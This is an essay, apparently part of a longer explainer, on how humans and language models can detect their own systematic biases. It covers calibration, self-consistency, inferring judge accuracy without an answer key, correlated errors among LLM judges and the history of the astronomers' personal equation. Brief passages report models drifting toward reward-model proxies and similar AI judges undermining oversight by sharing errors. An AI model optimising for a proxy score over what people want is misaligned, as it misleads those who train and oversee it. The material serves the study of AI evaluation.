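# What makes a systematic bias discoverable by the agent that has it

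## What does it mean for an agent to discover its own bias?

A systematic bias is a tendency to err, or to shift one's answers, in the same direction across many cases. People have such biases, and so do large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both count as agents here because they make judgements and could in principle examine them. An agent can find someone else's bias by comparing their answers with the right ones, if those are known. Finding its own is harder because the agent checking the judgements has the same bias, and its biased judgements look to it much like correct ones.

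### Bias and noise

Suppose someone weighs a 500 g piece of metal three times on a kitchen scale, and the display shows 519, 521 and 520 g. Every reading is about 20 g too high, but most people would think the scale was good because the readings agree to within 2 g. The 20 g error is bias, and the small scatter among the readings is noise, meaning variation with no constant direction.

An agent that reviews its own past judgements without a record of the right answers can see noise in them but not bias. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate this with a shooting range in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*. One team's shots cluster on the bull's-eye, another's cluster just as tightly some way off it, and a third team's scatter widely. From the back of the targets, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, the scattered team is still easy to pick out, but nobody can tell which of the other two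 shot better.

The two kinds of error combine by a simple rule. Take the error of each reading, square it, and average the squares. The result is the mean squared error:

(19² + 21² + 20²) / 3 = 1202 / 3 ≈ 400.67

The average error is 20, so the bias squared is 400. The readings differ from their own average of 520 by −1, 1 and 0, so their variance (the average squared distance from that average) is 2/3, or about 0.67. The sum is 400.67 again. This is no accident of the numbers. Write each error as the bias b plus a deviation d. Its square is b² + 2bd + d², and since the deviations add up to zero, the middle term vanishes in the average. What remains is

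mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Kahneman states the rule as "bias-squared plus noise-squared", where noise is the square root of the variance. In the kitchen example, noise accounts for about one six-hundredth of the total, and it is the only part the owner can work out from the readings alone.

More weighings do not reduce the rest of the error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in AI* (2022), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes bias from random error by the fact that random error balances out on average. The average of n readings typically differs from the scale's long-run average by the scatter divided by the square root of n. With a scatter of 0.8 g, a hundred weighings reduce that difference to 0.08 g. But the long-run average is still 520 g, so the extra weighings only make the owner more confident in the wrong weight.

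For some purposes this does no harm. In a UChicago News podcast, Sunstein gives the example of a scale that reads five pounds too high every morning. Its owner could still use it to track weight loss on a diet, because subtracting one morning's reading from another's removes the error.

If a second kitchen scale shows 501 g, the two scales disagree by about 19 g, so at least one of them must be off. The owner can't tell which from the readings alone. To find out, the owner needs an object whose weight somebody has established by other means. The international vocabulary of measurement from JCGM (2012), a joint committee of standards bodies, defines error as the measured value minus a reference value, and treats the error as known only when such a reference is available. NIST's *Bias*, an entry in a lexicon for forensic laboratories, describes how to calculate bias by averaging several measurements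 taken under identical conditions and finding the difference between that average and the known true value.

Once the owner learns that the metal is a certified 500 g weight, they can see that the scale reads 20 g, or 4 percent, too high. But they can't tell from one known weight whether the scale adds 20 g to every reading or inflates every reading by 4 percent. Weighing a certified kilogram would show which, since the display would read about 1,020 g in the first case and 1,040 g in the second. The owner could then correct any reading.

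### Two senses of "bias"

The scale is clearly wrong when it reads 20 g too high. Mistakes are harder to identify in judgements about people, where "bias" has two distinct meanings.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) use "bias" in a purely descriptive sense, for any systematic shift in a model's decisions caused by the presence or absence of some feature of the input. They had seven language models act as loan officers, among other roles, and gave each model paired versions of the same application. In one set of pairs, only the applicant's religious affiliation differed. Across 2,500 applications, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its written reasoning rarely revealed this. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected one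 version and as a tolerable one when it approved the other, without mentioning religion in either. Someone who read only one of the two responses would have seen an ordinary-looking credit decision.

The other use implies criticism, since a biased judge departs from a standard that a judge ought to meet. The philosopher Thomas Kelly builds a general account on this idea, defining bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. On his account, the word is pejorative when the norm is genuine and non-pejorative when the subject is, say, a weighted coin. *Bias*, a review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the counterexample of a basketball referee who always mistakes one kind of foul for another, equally often against both teams. The referee departs from the rules systematically, but the reviewer would call him incompetent, not biased. Berker (2025),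 in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a non-pejorative sense at all.

The dispute over the word matters less for the question of discovery. The referee errs in the same direction every time, and each call presumably seems right to him, so any method that reveals a prejudice to its owner must also work on his kind of mistake. The difference between the two senses matters more, because they call for different evidence. An agent can find a shift by changing one feature of the input and seeing whether its answers change. To find a departure, it also needs the standard, which may be a measured outcome, a rule of logic or probability, or an accepted norm (and people can dispute which norm is right). The paired loan applications are rather like the two kitchen scales. They show that religion affected the decisions, but not whether the model approved too many applicants of one kind or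 too few of the other. Whether the effect was wrong at all depends on a norm about lending that no number of pairs can supply, so Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgment to a later audit.

### Suspicion, measurement, recognition

"Discovering a bias" can mean anything from feeling vaguely uneasy to making a precise correction. Evidence that an agent has done one is often poor evidence that it has done another, so it helps to separate three grades of discovery.

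The weakest form of discovery is suspicion, in which the agent thinks its judgment may be biased. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) describes a law partner, Ms. Green, who interviews a young African-American attorney, finds him arrogant and not brilliant enough, and argues against hiring him. Afterwards she wonders whether his race influenced her. She may be right to wonder, but she can't see how her impression formed, and it would feel the same to her whether or not his race had influenced it.

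Measuring a bias means learning its direction and roughly its size. An agent that corrects on suspicion alone can make its judgment worse. Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, hold that people correct a bias only if they search for one, find a possible source, have some theory of its direction and magnitude, and are willing and able to adjust accordingly. The theory can be wrong. In their first experiment, 120 students read a speech in favour of compulsory final exams by a speaker who had earlier either praised their university or criticised it. Without a warning about bias, students agreed more with the likable speaker (0.18 against −0.35 on a standardised scale of attitudes). When warned not to let their opinion of the speaker influence them, students agreed slightly more with the unlikable speaker (0.23 against −0.07).

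In some conditions of the second experiment, students thought about the speech carefully enough that the speaker's likability had no effect on them. When they were told to correct for it anyway, they ended up more persuaded by the speaker they disliked. They had corrected for an influence that was not there, which created a bias in the opposite direction. The owner of the kitchen scale has the same problem if they have heard only that it "reads high" and subtract 40 g to be safe.

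Recognition, the grade that people usually want, is knowing that the bias is affecting the judgement one is making now. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, explains why it does not follow from the other grades. A bias is a disposition that carries a risk of error, so a biased person can still get a given case right. In one example, a man at a school music contest says that Aksel played best, and he turns out to be Aksel's father. That seems reason enough to discount his opinion, unless he is also a professional contest judge whose training helps him avoid favouritism. To conclude that the bias probably affects his verdict, one needs reason to think that fatherhood sways such judgements, that it applies here, and that nothing known to be present counteracts it. The father needs the same reasons to conclude this about himself.

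Measuring a bias does more to help an agent recognise it when the bias is large relative to everything else that affects the agent's answers. The scale's offset is 20 g and its scatter is about 1 g, so anyone who knows the offset knows the approximate error in every reading. In the loan decisions, a net difference of 3.7 points means that the religious detail produces about four more approvals per hundred applications than its absence would. Even someone who knows this figure exactly cannot tell whether a particular approved application is one of the four. Running that application again without the detail would help, but a single changed answer may be chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues count changes in both directions over many pairs and test whether one direction is more common.

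The grades don't have to come in order either. An agent may catch a plain mistake in one answer and fix it without ever learning that it makes the same mistake every week.

### How a language model acquires a quirk

People inherit their biases or acquire them over a lifetime, while a language model gets its tendencies in training. Developers first adjust the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, until it is good at predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. Then they fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour, for instance so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have continued the text.

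Many developers also train on human preferences. In the method described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns from their choices how to score an answer. Further training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers while keeping it close to a reference version. The score is only a proxy for what people want, so where the two differ, training pushes the model towards answers that score well rather than answers people want.

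A quirk is a specific tendency that a model picked up in this process, whether or not anyone intended it. A very small cause may be enough to produce one. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama model, one from before and one from after training on human preferences, by having both continue nearly ten thousand half-finished medical abstracts. The word "nuanced" went from 0.6 uses per million words in the earlier version to 51.4 in the later one. They also recruited 400 people to choose between abstracts that differed mainly in how many such favoured words they contained. In the 4,039 choices that passed quality checks, people chose the version with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time. Few raters could notice such a slight preference in their own choices. This preference plausibly contributed to the model's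 habit, but the study doesn't prove it, because the two Llama versions differ in other ways too, and the experiment imitated the rating step without training a model on the results.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one quirk much further, explaining how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. People first suspected the problem after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained of an overfamiliar tone, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent.

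Finding the cause took months longer. Staff noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. A reward meant to encourage that personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited. Mentions of goblins also increased in answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI attributes this to rewarded habits spreading in training, especially when developers reuse a model's own output for fine-tuning.

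Even after the investigators knew the cause, recognizing the bias took judgement. One "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, and when staff looked into other creatures, most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped the investigators compare outputs, but they also had usage records for a whole product and access to the reward signals. A model in the middle of a single conversation has neither, and it has at most one mention of a goblin to judge from.

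### Three routes for the agent itself

One way an agent can look for bias on its own is introspection, which means learning about its states or tendencies from the inside, without observing its behaviour. Ms. Green introspects when she asks herself whether race influenced her decision. A researcher invites a language model to introspect by asking whether it favours some kind of applicant, without showing it any of its past decisions. Introspection has been doubted since *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes.

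In self-evaluation, an agent judges the quality or correctness of its own outputs, as a writer does with a draft or a model does when asked to check its answer. This can reveal individual errors. Whether it reveals a bias depends on whether the agent notices that the errors lean the same way, and on whether its checking shares the bias. A check that shares the bias can repeat the original error, as when someone weighs a piece of metal again on the same inaccurate scale.

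In self-testing, the agent varies the input, records its own responses and looks for a pattern, much as an outside experimenter would. In a test from *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, readers start a phone's stopwatch and, without looking, press the lap button five times at what feel like ten-second intervals. Laps of 9.1, 9.3, 9.2, 9.4 and 9.0 seconds would average 9.2, a bias of −0.8 seconds, with a scatter of about 0.14. The phone both records the laps and provides the accurate timing needed to measure the bias. To find out whether music speeds up their sense of time, a person could time some laps in silence and some with music playing. This wouldn't require an accurate stopwatch, because one that ran steadily slow would get every lap wrong but still show the difference.

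## What evidence can reveal a bias to the agent that has it?

To tell whether a judgement is biased, an agent has to compare it with something else. It can use its other judgements, how events turned out, or other judges' answers to the same questions. Each of these comparisons misses some biases completely.

### Contradictions among one's own judgements

Someone who gives a probability of 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain can tell they have made a mistake without checking a weather record, because the two numbers should add up to 1 and they add up to 1.2. This person would think it fair to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If they bought both, they would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whether or not it rained.

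The contradiction shows the net error across the two judgements, but not how much of it belongs to each. If the right probability of rain is p, the judgement about rain is too high by 0.7 − p and the judgement about no rain is too high by 0.5 − (1 − p). These add up to 0.2 whatever p is. If p is 0.5, the whole error is in the judgement about rain. If p is 0.9, the person was 0.2 too low about rain and 0.4 too high about no rain. If their pairs of judgements add up to about 1.2 week after week, they have found a systematic bias towards high probabilities, but they still don't know whether they expect too much rain.

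A bias that raises one judgement and lowers its partner by the same amount creates no inconsistency for the agent to notice. If a picnic planner gives rain a probability of 0.8 and no rain 0.2, when the right figures are 0.6 and 0.4, his probabilities still add up to 1. A kitchen scale that inflates every weight by 4 percent also passes a consistency check, because the reading for two pieces weighed together equals the sum of their separate readings.

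In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (*Science*, 1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe how a person can commit the gambler's fallacy, expecting tails more strongly the longer a run of heads has lasted, and still have coherent probabilities. For two tosses, he might give 0.2 to two heads, 0.2 to two tails and 0.3 to each of the mixed orders. These add up to 1 and give each toss, taken alone, an even chance of heads. After one head, he gives tails a probability of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. No set of bets at his odds would guarantee him a loss. His probabilities conflict only with another belief he probably holds, that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that a person's probabilities must fit "the entire web of beliefs", and that no simple formal procedure can check this.

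If the gambler really believed that a tail is more likely after a head, he would have to toss coins to discover his bias. He would expect about 60 tails in 100 tosses that each follow a head, but a fair coin would give him 50, give or take 5.

An agent can hold contradictory judgements without noticing, because it has to compare the right ones to find the contradiction. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble put back after it was drawn. Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red (a chance of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48) to betting on one red from a bag that was half red (0.5). Most also preferred the half-red bag to betting on at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was only 10 percent red (about 0.52).

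These two mistakes are consistent with each other. Drawing no red in seven tries from the 10 percent bag is exactly as likely as drawing red all seven times from the 90 percent bag, so the chances of the two long bets must add up to 1. A person who put them at 0.55 and 0.45 would get both comparisons wrong and still pass the check that caught the rain forecaster. They would find the contradiction only by multiplying seven 0.9s together, which the people who chose these bets had evidently not done.

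Sometimes one person's answers don't contain the contradiction that would reveal a bias. Tversky and Kahneman told some people that a set of personality sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Both groups gave nearly the same probability that a given sketch described an engineer. By the rules of probability, the odds should have differed by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4. But each participant saw only one version, and any single answer could have been reasonable. To catch their own error, participants would have had to answer both versions. Researchers use the same method to check language models for consistency.

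### Outcomes, and why people seldom learn from them

A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but it often takes a record of the facts to show what. In another of the 1974 experiments, one group estimated 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each, they named a value that they thought had 9 to 1 odds of being above, or below, the true figure. A second group saw typical values from the first group and gave their own odds for each. They should have answered 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1.

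The mismatch alone doesn't show which group to believe. Tversky and Kahneman compared both groups' answers with the true values and found that both were miscalibrated. Events the first group put at 10 percent happened 24 percent of the time, so that group was too sure of itself. Events the second group put at 34 percent on average happened 26 percent of the time, so that group was too cautious.

An agent can test its calibration by comparing its stated confidence with how often its answers turn out right. People are often poorly calibrated. When researchers asked for a range that was 98 percent certain to contain some quantity, the true value fell outside the range about 30 percent of the time in most studies. Sophisticated participants made the same mistake as naive ones, and scoring rules that rewarded good calibration did not eliminate it.

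Most adults have made thousands of predictions and seen the outcomes of many of them, so it is odd that they fail to notice such a large error. Tversky and Kahneman explain it by how people sort their experiences. A single outcome can't contradict a stated probability of 0.9, because an event with that probability should fail to happen one time in ten. To detect the error, the judge has to check a group of predictions that were all given the same probability. If five out of ten predictions made at 0.9 fail, that is good evidence of a bias, since a well-calibrated judge would have at least five failures in only about one of every 600 sets of ten. But people don't naturally group events by the probability they assigned. They may remember a job interview, a football match and a late train without connecting them as predictions they were 90 percent sure of.

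Other ways of grouping can hide the error. Suppose someone makes ten predictions at 0.9 and ten at 0.1, and half of each set come true. The average stated probability is 0.5, and half of all the events happened, so the overall record looks perfect. Sorting the predictions by subject could also hide the error.

The paper supports this explanation with an analogy. Average word length varies more between successive lines of a text than between successive pages. Every reader has seen enough text to learn this, but hardly anyone has, because nobody attends to the average word length of a line. The analogy makes the explanation plausible but doesn't test it. The explanation also fits the failure of rewards, since wanting to be accurate doesn't by itself lead people to keep a tally. In everyday life, people seldom even put a number on what they expect, so they have no estimates to sort.

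A small bias also takes a long tally to detect. If the stated probability is 0.5 and the true rate differs by 3.7 percentage points (the size of the religion effect in the loan experiment), it takes about 730 recorded outcomes to distinguish the difference from chance, using a threshold of twice the typical random error. Few people have that many comparable predictions.

### When feedback teaches and when it misleads

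Kahneman later worked with Gary Klein, who had spent much of his career studying experts such as firefighters, to find out when experience does produce good intuition. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), gives two conditions. The environment has to be regular, with stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next, and the person needs long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

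Weather forecasters are the standard example of people well placed to discover their own bias. When they give a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains on roughly 70 percent of those days. Their job gives them nearly everything they need to tally forecasts against outcomes, because they state a number for the same question every day and learn the answer soon afterwards. Their forecasts also cannot change the weather. However, Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters are better at routine predictions of temperature and rain than at predicting hail.

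Professionals are often good at some of their tasks and not at others. On one list that Kahneman and Klein cite, livestock judges and test pilots show real expertise, stockbrokers and personnel selectors perform poorly despite their experience, and nurses, physicians and auditors appear in both groups. Clear feedback on the tasks people do well can make them overconfident about the rest. A financial analyst may learn quickly whether a short-term judgement was right, but hear about long-term failures only years later and in a form that is easy to explain away.

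Plentiful feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected the people he suspected. Even if he had kept a careful tally, his hunches would have looked very accurate. To find his mistake, he would have had to leave some of the suspected patients unexamined and see whether they fell ill.

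A loan officer who is too strict with one kind of applicant learns which approved applicants repay, but never learns whether the rejected ones would have. The officer can discover mistaken approvals but not mistaken rejections, so the bias can last indefinitely.

Kahneman and Klein asked when to trust an expert's intuition, but an agent can discover a bias under less demanding conditions. They regard the future price of an individual stock as practically unpredictable, so practice won't make someone good at picking stocks. But a stock picker who gives every tip a 90 percent chance of making money can still find out that half of them lose money. An unpredictable environment limits how accurate people can be, but they can still learn how inaccurate they are if the outcomes become known and somebody records them.

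A language model that answers users' questions normally gets no record of how its answers turned out. The conversation tends to end before the outcome is known, and the model cannot tally outcomes across conversations unless someone stores them and shows them to it. It can get another model's opinion much more easily.

### Three judges and no answer key

When two judges disagree, their disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. With three judges, you can sometimes work out how accurate each one is without knowing any of the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a method of this kind for medical records, where several observers may record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the truth. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a version simple enough to derive in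 a few lines.

Three judges answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. The right answer to a question is y, coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the judges' answers are x₁, x₂ and x₃ in the same code. Judge 1 is right with probability a₁. The product x₁y is +1 when judge 1 is right and −1 when wrong, so its average over many questions is a₁ − (1 − a₁), or 2a₁ − 1.

Nobody can calculate that average directly, because nobody knows y. But y drops out when one multiplies two judges' answers together. Since y² is always 1, x₁x₂ equals (x₁y)(x₂y). Let c₁₂ be the average of x₁x₂, which is simply the share of questions on which the two judges agree minus the share on which they disagree. If the judges make their errors independently, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

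c₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The same holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels everything that concerns judges 2 and 3:

(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose the judges' true accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Then c₁₂ = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Judge 1 could work out these three numbers from only a record of who agreed with whom. It could then calculate 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, take the square root to get 0.8, and conclude correctly that it is right 90 percent of the time.

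The last step relies on an assumption, because −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree with each other exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Fu and colleagues therefore assume that the judges do better than chance on average. This assumption is usually safe, but it rules out the case where a strong bias has made most of the judges wrong most of the time.

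The formula also needs a fair amount of data. With only a hundred questions, chance would typically move the 0.24 up or down by about 0.1, and the estimate would move with it. If judge 2 or judge 3 did no better than guessing, c₂₃ would be close to zero, and dividing by it would give a meaningless estimate.

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal a bias, because a judge who errs 20 percent of the time might err equally in both directions or always by saying yes. The method in the tradition of Dawid and Skene can distinguish these cases by separately estimating how often each judge says yes when the truth is no and no when the truth is yes. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and scores each judge against it. It then uses the scores to weight the votes and make a better guess, and repeats this until the estimates settle. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking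 and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, warn that the procedure can settle on a poor solution if it starts from a poor guess.

### When the judges share an error

This method relies mainly on the assumption that the judges' errors are independent, meaning that when judge 1 gets a question wrong, judges 2 and 3 are no more likely than usual to get it wrong. Parisi and colleagues suggest that this may roughly hold for advisers who haven't communicated, or for programs built on different principles or different sources of information, but it fails when the judges share a bias.

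Suppose the three judges all give the wrong answer on a random tenth of the questions and behave as before on the rest. Judge 1's true accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The judges always agree on the shared errors, so each c becomes 0.1 plus nine tenths of its old value. The new values are 0.532, 0.388 and 0.316, and the formula estimates judge 1's accuracy at about 0.90.

| Judge | Accuracy with independent errors | Formula's estimate | Accuracy with shared errors | Formula's estimate |
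|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

All three judges have become less accurate, but the estimates have stayed the same or gone up because the formula treats the extra agreement as a sign of accuracy. A cleverer formula would not solve the problem, because the pairs would have agreed exactly as often if all three judges had been right on that tenth of the questions, and judge 1's accuracy would then have been 0.91. Records of agreement can look the same whether a set of questions is easy or everyone has the same bias on it.

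More judges help if only some of them share the bias. Parisi and colleagues consider a "cartel" of judges who aim at a false target. When all the judges err independently, one number per judge is enough to account for how each pair's answers vary together. A cartel detectably disturbs this pattern, and a method that looks for the pattern is largely unaffected by a small cartel. If the cartel were the majority, however, the same method would tend to treat the cartel's target as the truth and the honest judges as outliers.

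An agent can use other judges to find a bias that only it or a minority has. When nearly everyone shares the bias, the other judges' agreement is worse than no evidence, because it gives the agent a reason to stop looking.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Whether language models can find their biases by consulting one another depends on how many errors they share. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by comparing pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models, the two wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when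 they came from different companies.

Accurate models agree more often simply because they are both right more often. Two independent models that are each right on 90 percent of questions will both be right on 81 percent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) therefore measures similarity by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing the remainder by its maximum possible value. A score of zero means that two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. Across 130 models, each compared only with models of similar ability from other developers, the score rose with ability.

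Goel and colleagues also found that this similarity distorts judging when they asked nine models to mark other models' answers right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent against 41). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for those models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues describe how a judge with a mistaken belief accepts the same mistake from another model and rejects the right answer.

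Studies from 2026 suggest that newer models have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared mistakes, the models reported a contradiction where most people did not, although only about a sixth of the right answers were contradictions. Because the models tended to err in the same direction, this was largely a shared bias in the strict sense.

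Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, then averaging their votes reduces random error only as much as this number of independent judges would:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Rewording the question made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. The Dawid-Skene method did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on this task (70.7 percent against 72.0), though slightly better on another.

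People seemed to do better, with ten annotators providing between 4 and 6 effective votes, depending on the dataset. But the comparison favors them because Kohli used the human majority as the right answer, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

Strong commercial models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the three were worth 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges made from five smaller open-weight models, tested on a larger set of pairs, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were worth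 about 3.5 independent votes.

When one of the three commercial models is wrong, another is also wrong about 60 percent of the time. A model that compared its judgments with another's would therefore find only about 40 percent of its own errors. Comparison with an equally accurate judge whose errors were independent would reveal about 92 percent.

A weaker judge might disagree with more of a strong model's errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 between the errors of the strong models and those of the small ones. Since the small models were right about two thirds of the time, one of them would contradict about 55 percent of a strong model's errors. But it would also contradict many of the strong model's correct answers, and only about one objection in eight would be justified. The strong model would have to check every objection to benefit.

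Nobody has established why the errors coincide. Question difficulty can't fully explain it, because the correlation among the strong models on this test hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small models found each item. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a different kind of AI grader also shared most of its confident errors with language models. The researchers list possible causes, including similar training, an overly literal reading of the marking instructions and a reluctance to give top marks, but their data could not separate these. Some of the apparent errors may also reflect unwritten conventions that the human raters followed.

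Part of the difficulty is that a panel's agreement is persuasive. Tversky and Kahneman observed in 1974 that redundant evidence makes people more confident even as it makes their predictions less accurate, and agreement among several similar models is redundant evidence. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers before relying on their votes. In the three-judge example above, a hundred such questions would measure judge 1's accuracy with a typical error of about 0.04, which would usually be enough to show that the true figure is nearer 0.81 than 0.90. No number of questions without trusted answers could show this.

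## How did people discover their own cognitive biases?

Astronomers first found a bias in their own observations by comparing one observer with another. They later measured it by timing an event whose true time they knew. In the late 1960s, two psychologists found very different biases by starting from their own wrong intuitions about problems they knew how to solve.

### Half a second at Greenwich

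Eighteenth-century astronomers worked out a star's position partly by timing when the Earth's rotation carried it past a thin wire in the telescope's field of view. The observer watched the star while listening to a clock tick off the seconds, and estimated the moment of crossing to a fraction of a second. The Earth turns 15 arcseconds every second (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so an observer who is 0.8 seconds late puts the star 12 arcseconds out of place.

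Nevil Maskelyne, England's Astronomer Royal, complained in his observations for 1796 that his assistant Kinnebrook was recording times too late. According to Chest of Books' *Personal Equation*, Maskelyne wrote that Kinnebrook began recording them half a second late in August 1795 and was about 0.8 seconds late by 1796. Kinnebrook seemed unable to break the habit, and Maskelyne dismissed him, though he also called him "diligent and useful".

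Maskelyne had no independent record of when the stars crossed the wire, only his own times, which he assumed were right. A gap of 0.8 seconds could mean that Kinnebrook was 0.8 seconds late, that Maskelyne was 0.8 seconds early, or anything in between. The growth of the gap from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds doesn't show whose times were off, because either man could have drifted. Later astronomers trusted Kinnebrook's observations as much as Maskelyne's.

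Kinnebrook's letters, which resurfaced in 1985, describe a months-long dispute with Maskelyne. Lund argues in *'A Vitious Way of Observing'* that astronomers might have discovered the effect 20 years earlier if Maskelyne had taken his assistant's side seriously. That seems plausible to me only in that the discovery needed no new instrument.

Maskelyne already had two sets of times, and he would only have had to consider that either set, including his own, might be wrong.

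Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, who directed the observatory at Königsberg in Prussia, did treat his own times that way. When he and another astronomer timed the same stars, Bessel's times were more than a second earlier, a bigger gap than the one Kinnebrook was fired for. According to Hoffmann's *Constant differences* (2007), Bessel noticed the error in 1823 and described it as an "involuntary constant difference" between observers. It was later named the "personal equation".

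As with the two kitchen scales, such comparisons can't show who is right. If a star crosses the wire at time t, one observer records t + a and another records t + b, where a and b are their personal errors. Subtracting the second record from the first cancels t and leaves a − b. A third observer with error c adds only one independent difference, b − c, because a − c is the sum of the other two. If all three observers recorded every crossing a second later, none of the differences would change.

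For some work, observers needed to know only how their errors differed. Astronomers at Melbourne Observatory observed the same stars and adjusted their results to a common standard, according to Museums Victoria. In 1883, when the Australian observatories set out to measure their longitudes more accurately, the scientist Pietro Baracchi visited each of them to compare his personal equation with those of the main observers. The differences were typically no more than a quarter to a third of a second, or about 90 to 120 metres on the ground at Melbourne's latitude. An error shared by every observer would not have mattered, because the difference in longitude between two observatories depends on the difference between their times.

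To find their absolute error, astronomers needed an event whose true time they knew. Later in the nineteenth century they built devices that replaced the real star with an artificial one or a moving wire. In *Variability of Personal Equation*, Rogers describes one in which the observer watches a moving wire through a small telescope and presses a key when it lines up with a fixed one. The key breaks an electric circuit and leaves a mark on a record, which a clock also marks every two seconds. Rogers compares the observer's mark with an earlier one that shows when the wire started its run between two fixed wires. If the run takes 3.0 seconds and the marks are 3.2 seconds apart, the observer is 0.2 seconds late.

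An astronomer could use such a device alone, and use it again a month later to see whether the error had changed. But it would measure only the error made with that device. Someone who presses a key 0.2 seconds late may be early or late by a different amount when listening to a clock and estimating tenths of a second.

### Two psychologists examine their own intuitions

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Kinnebrook or Bessel could feel that his timing was off. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky could often feel their own intuitions going wrong, because they worked on problems whose answers they already knew.

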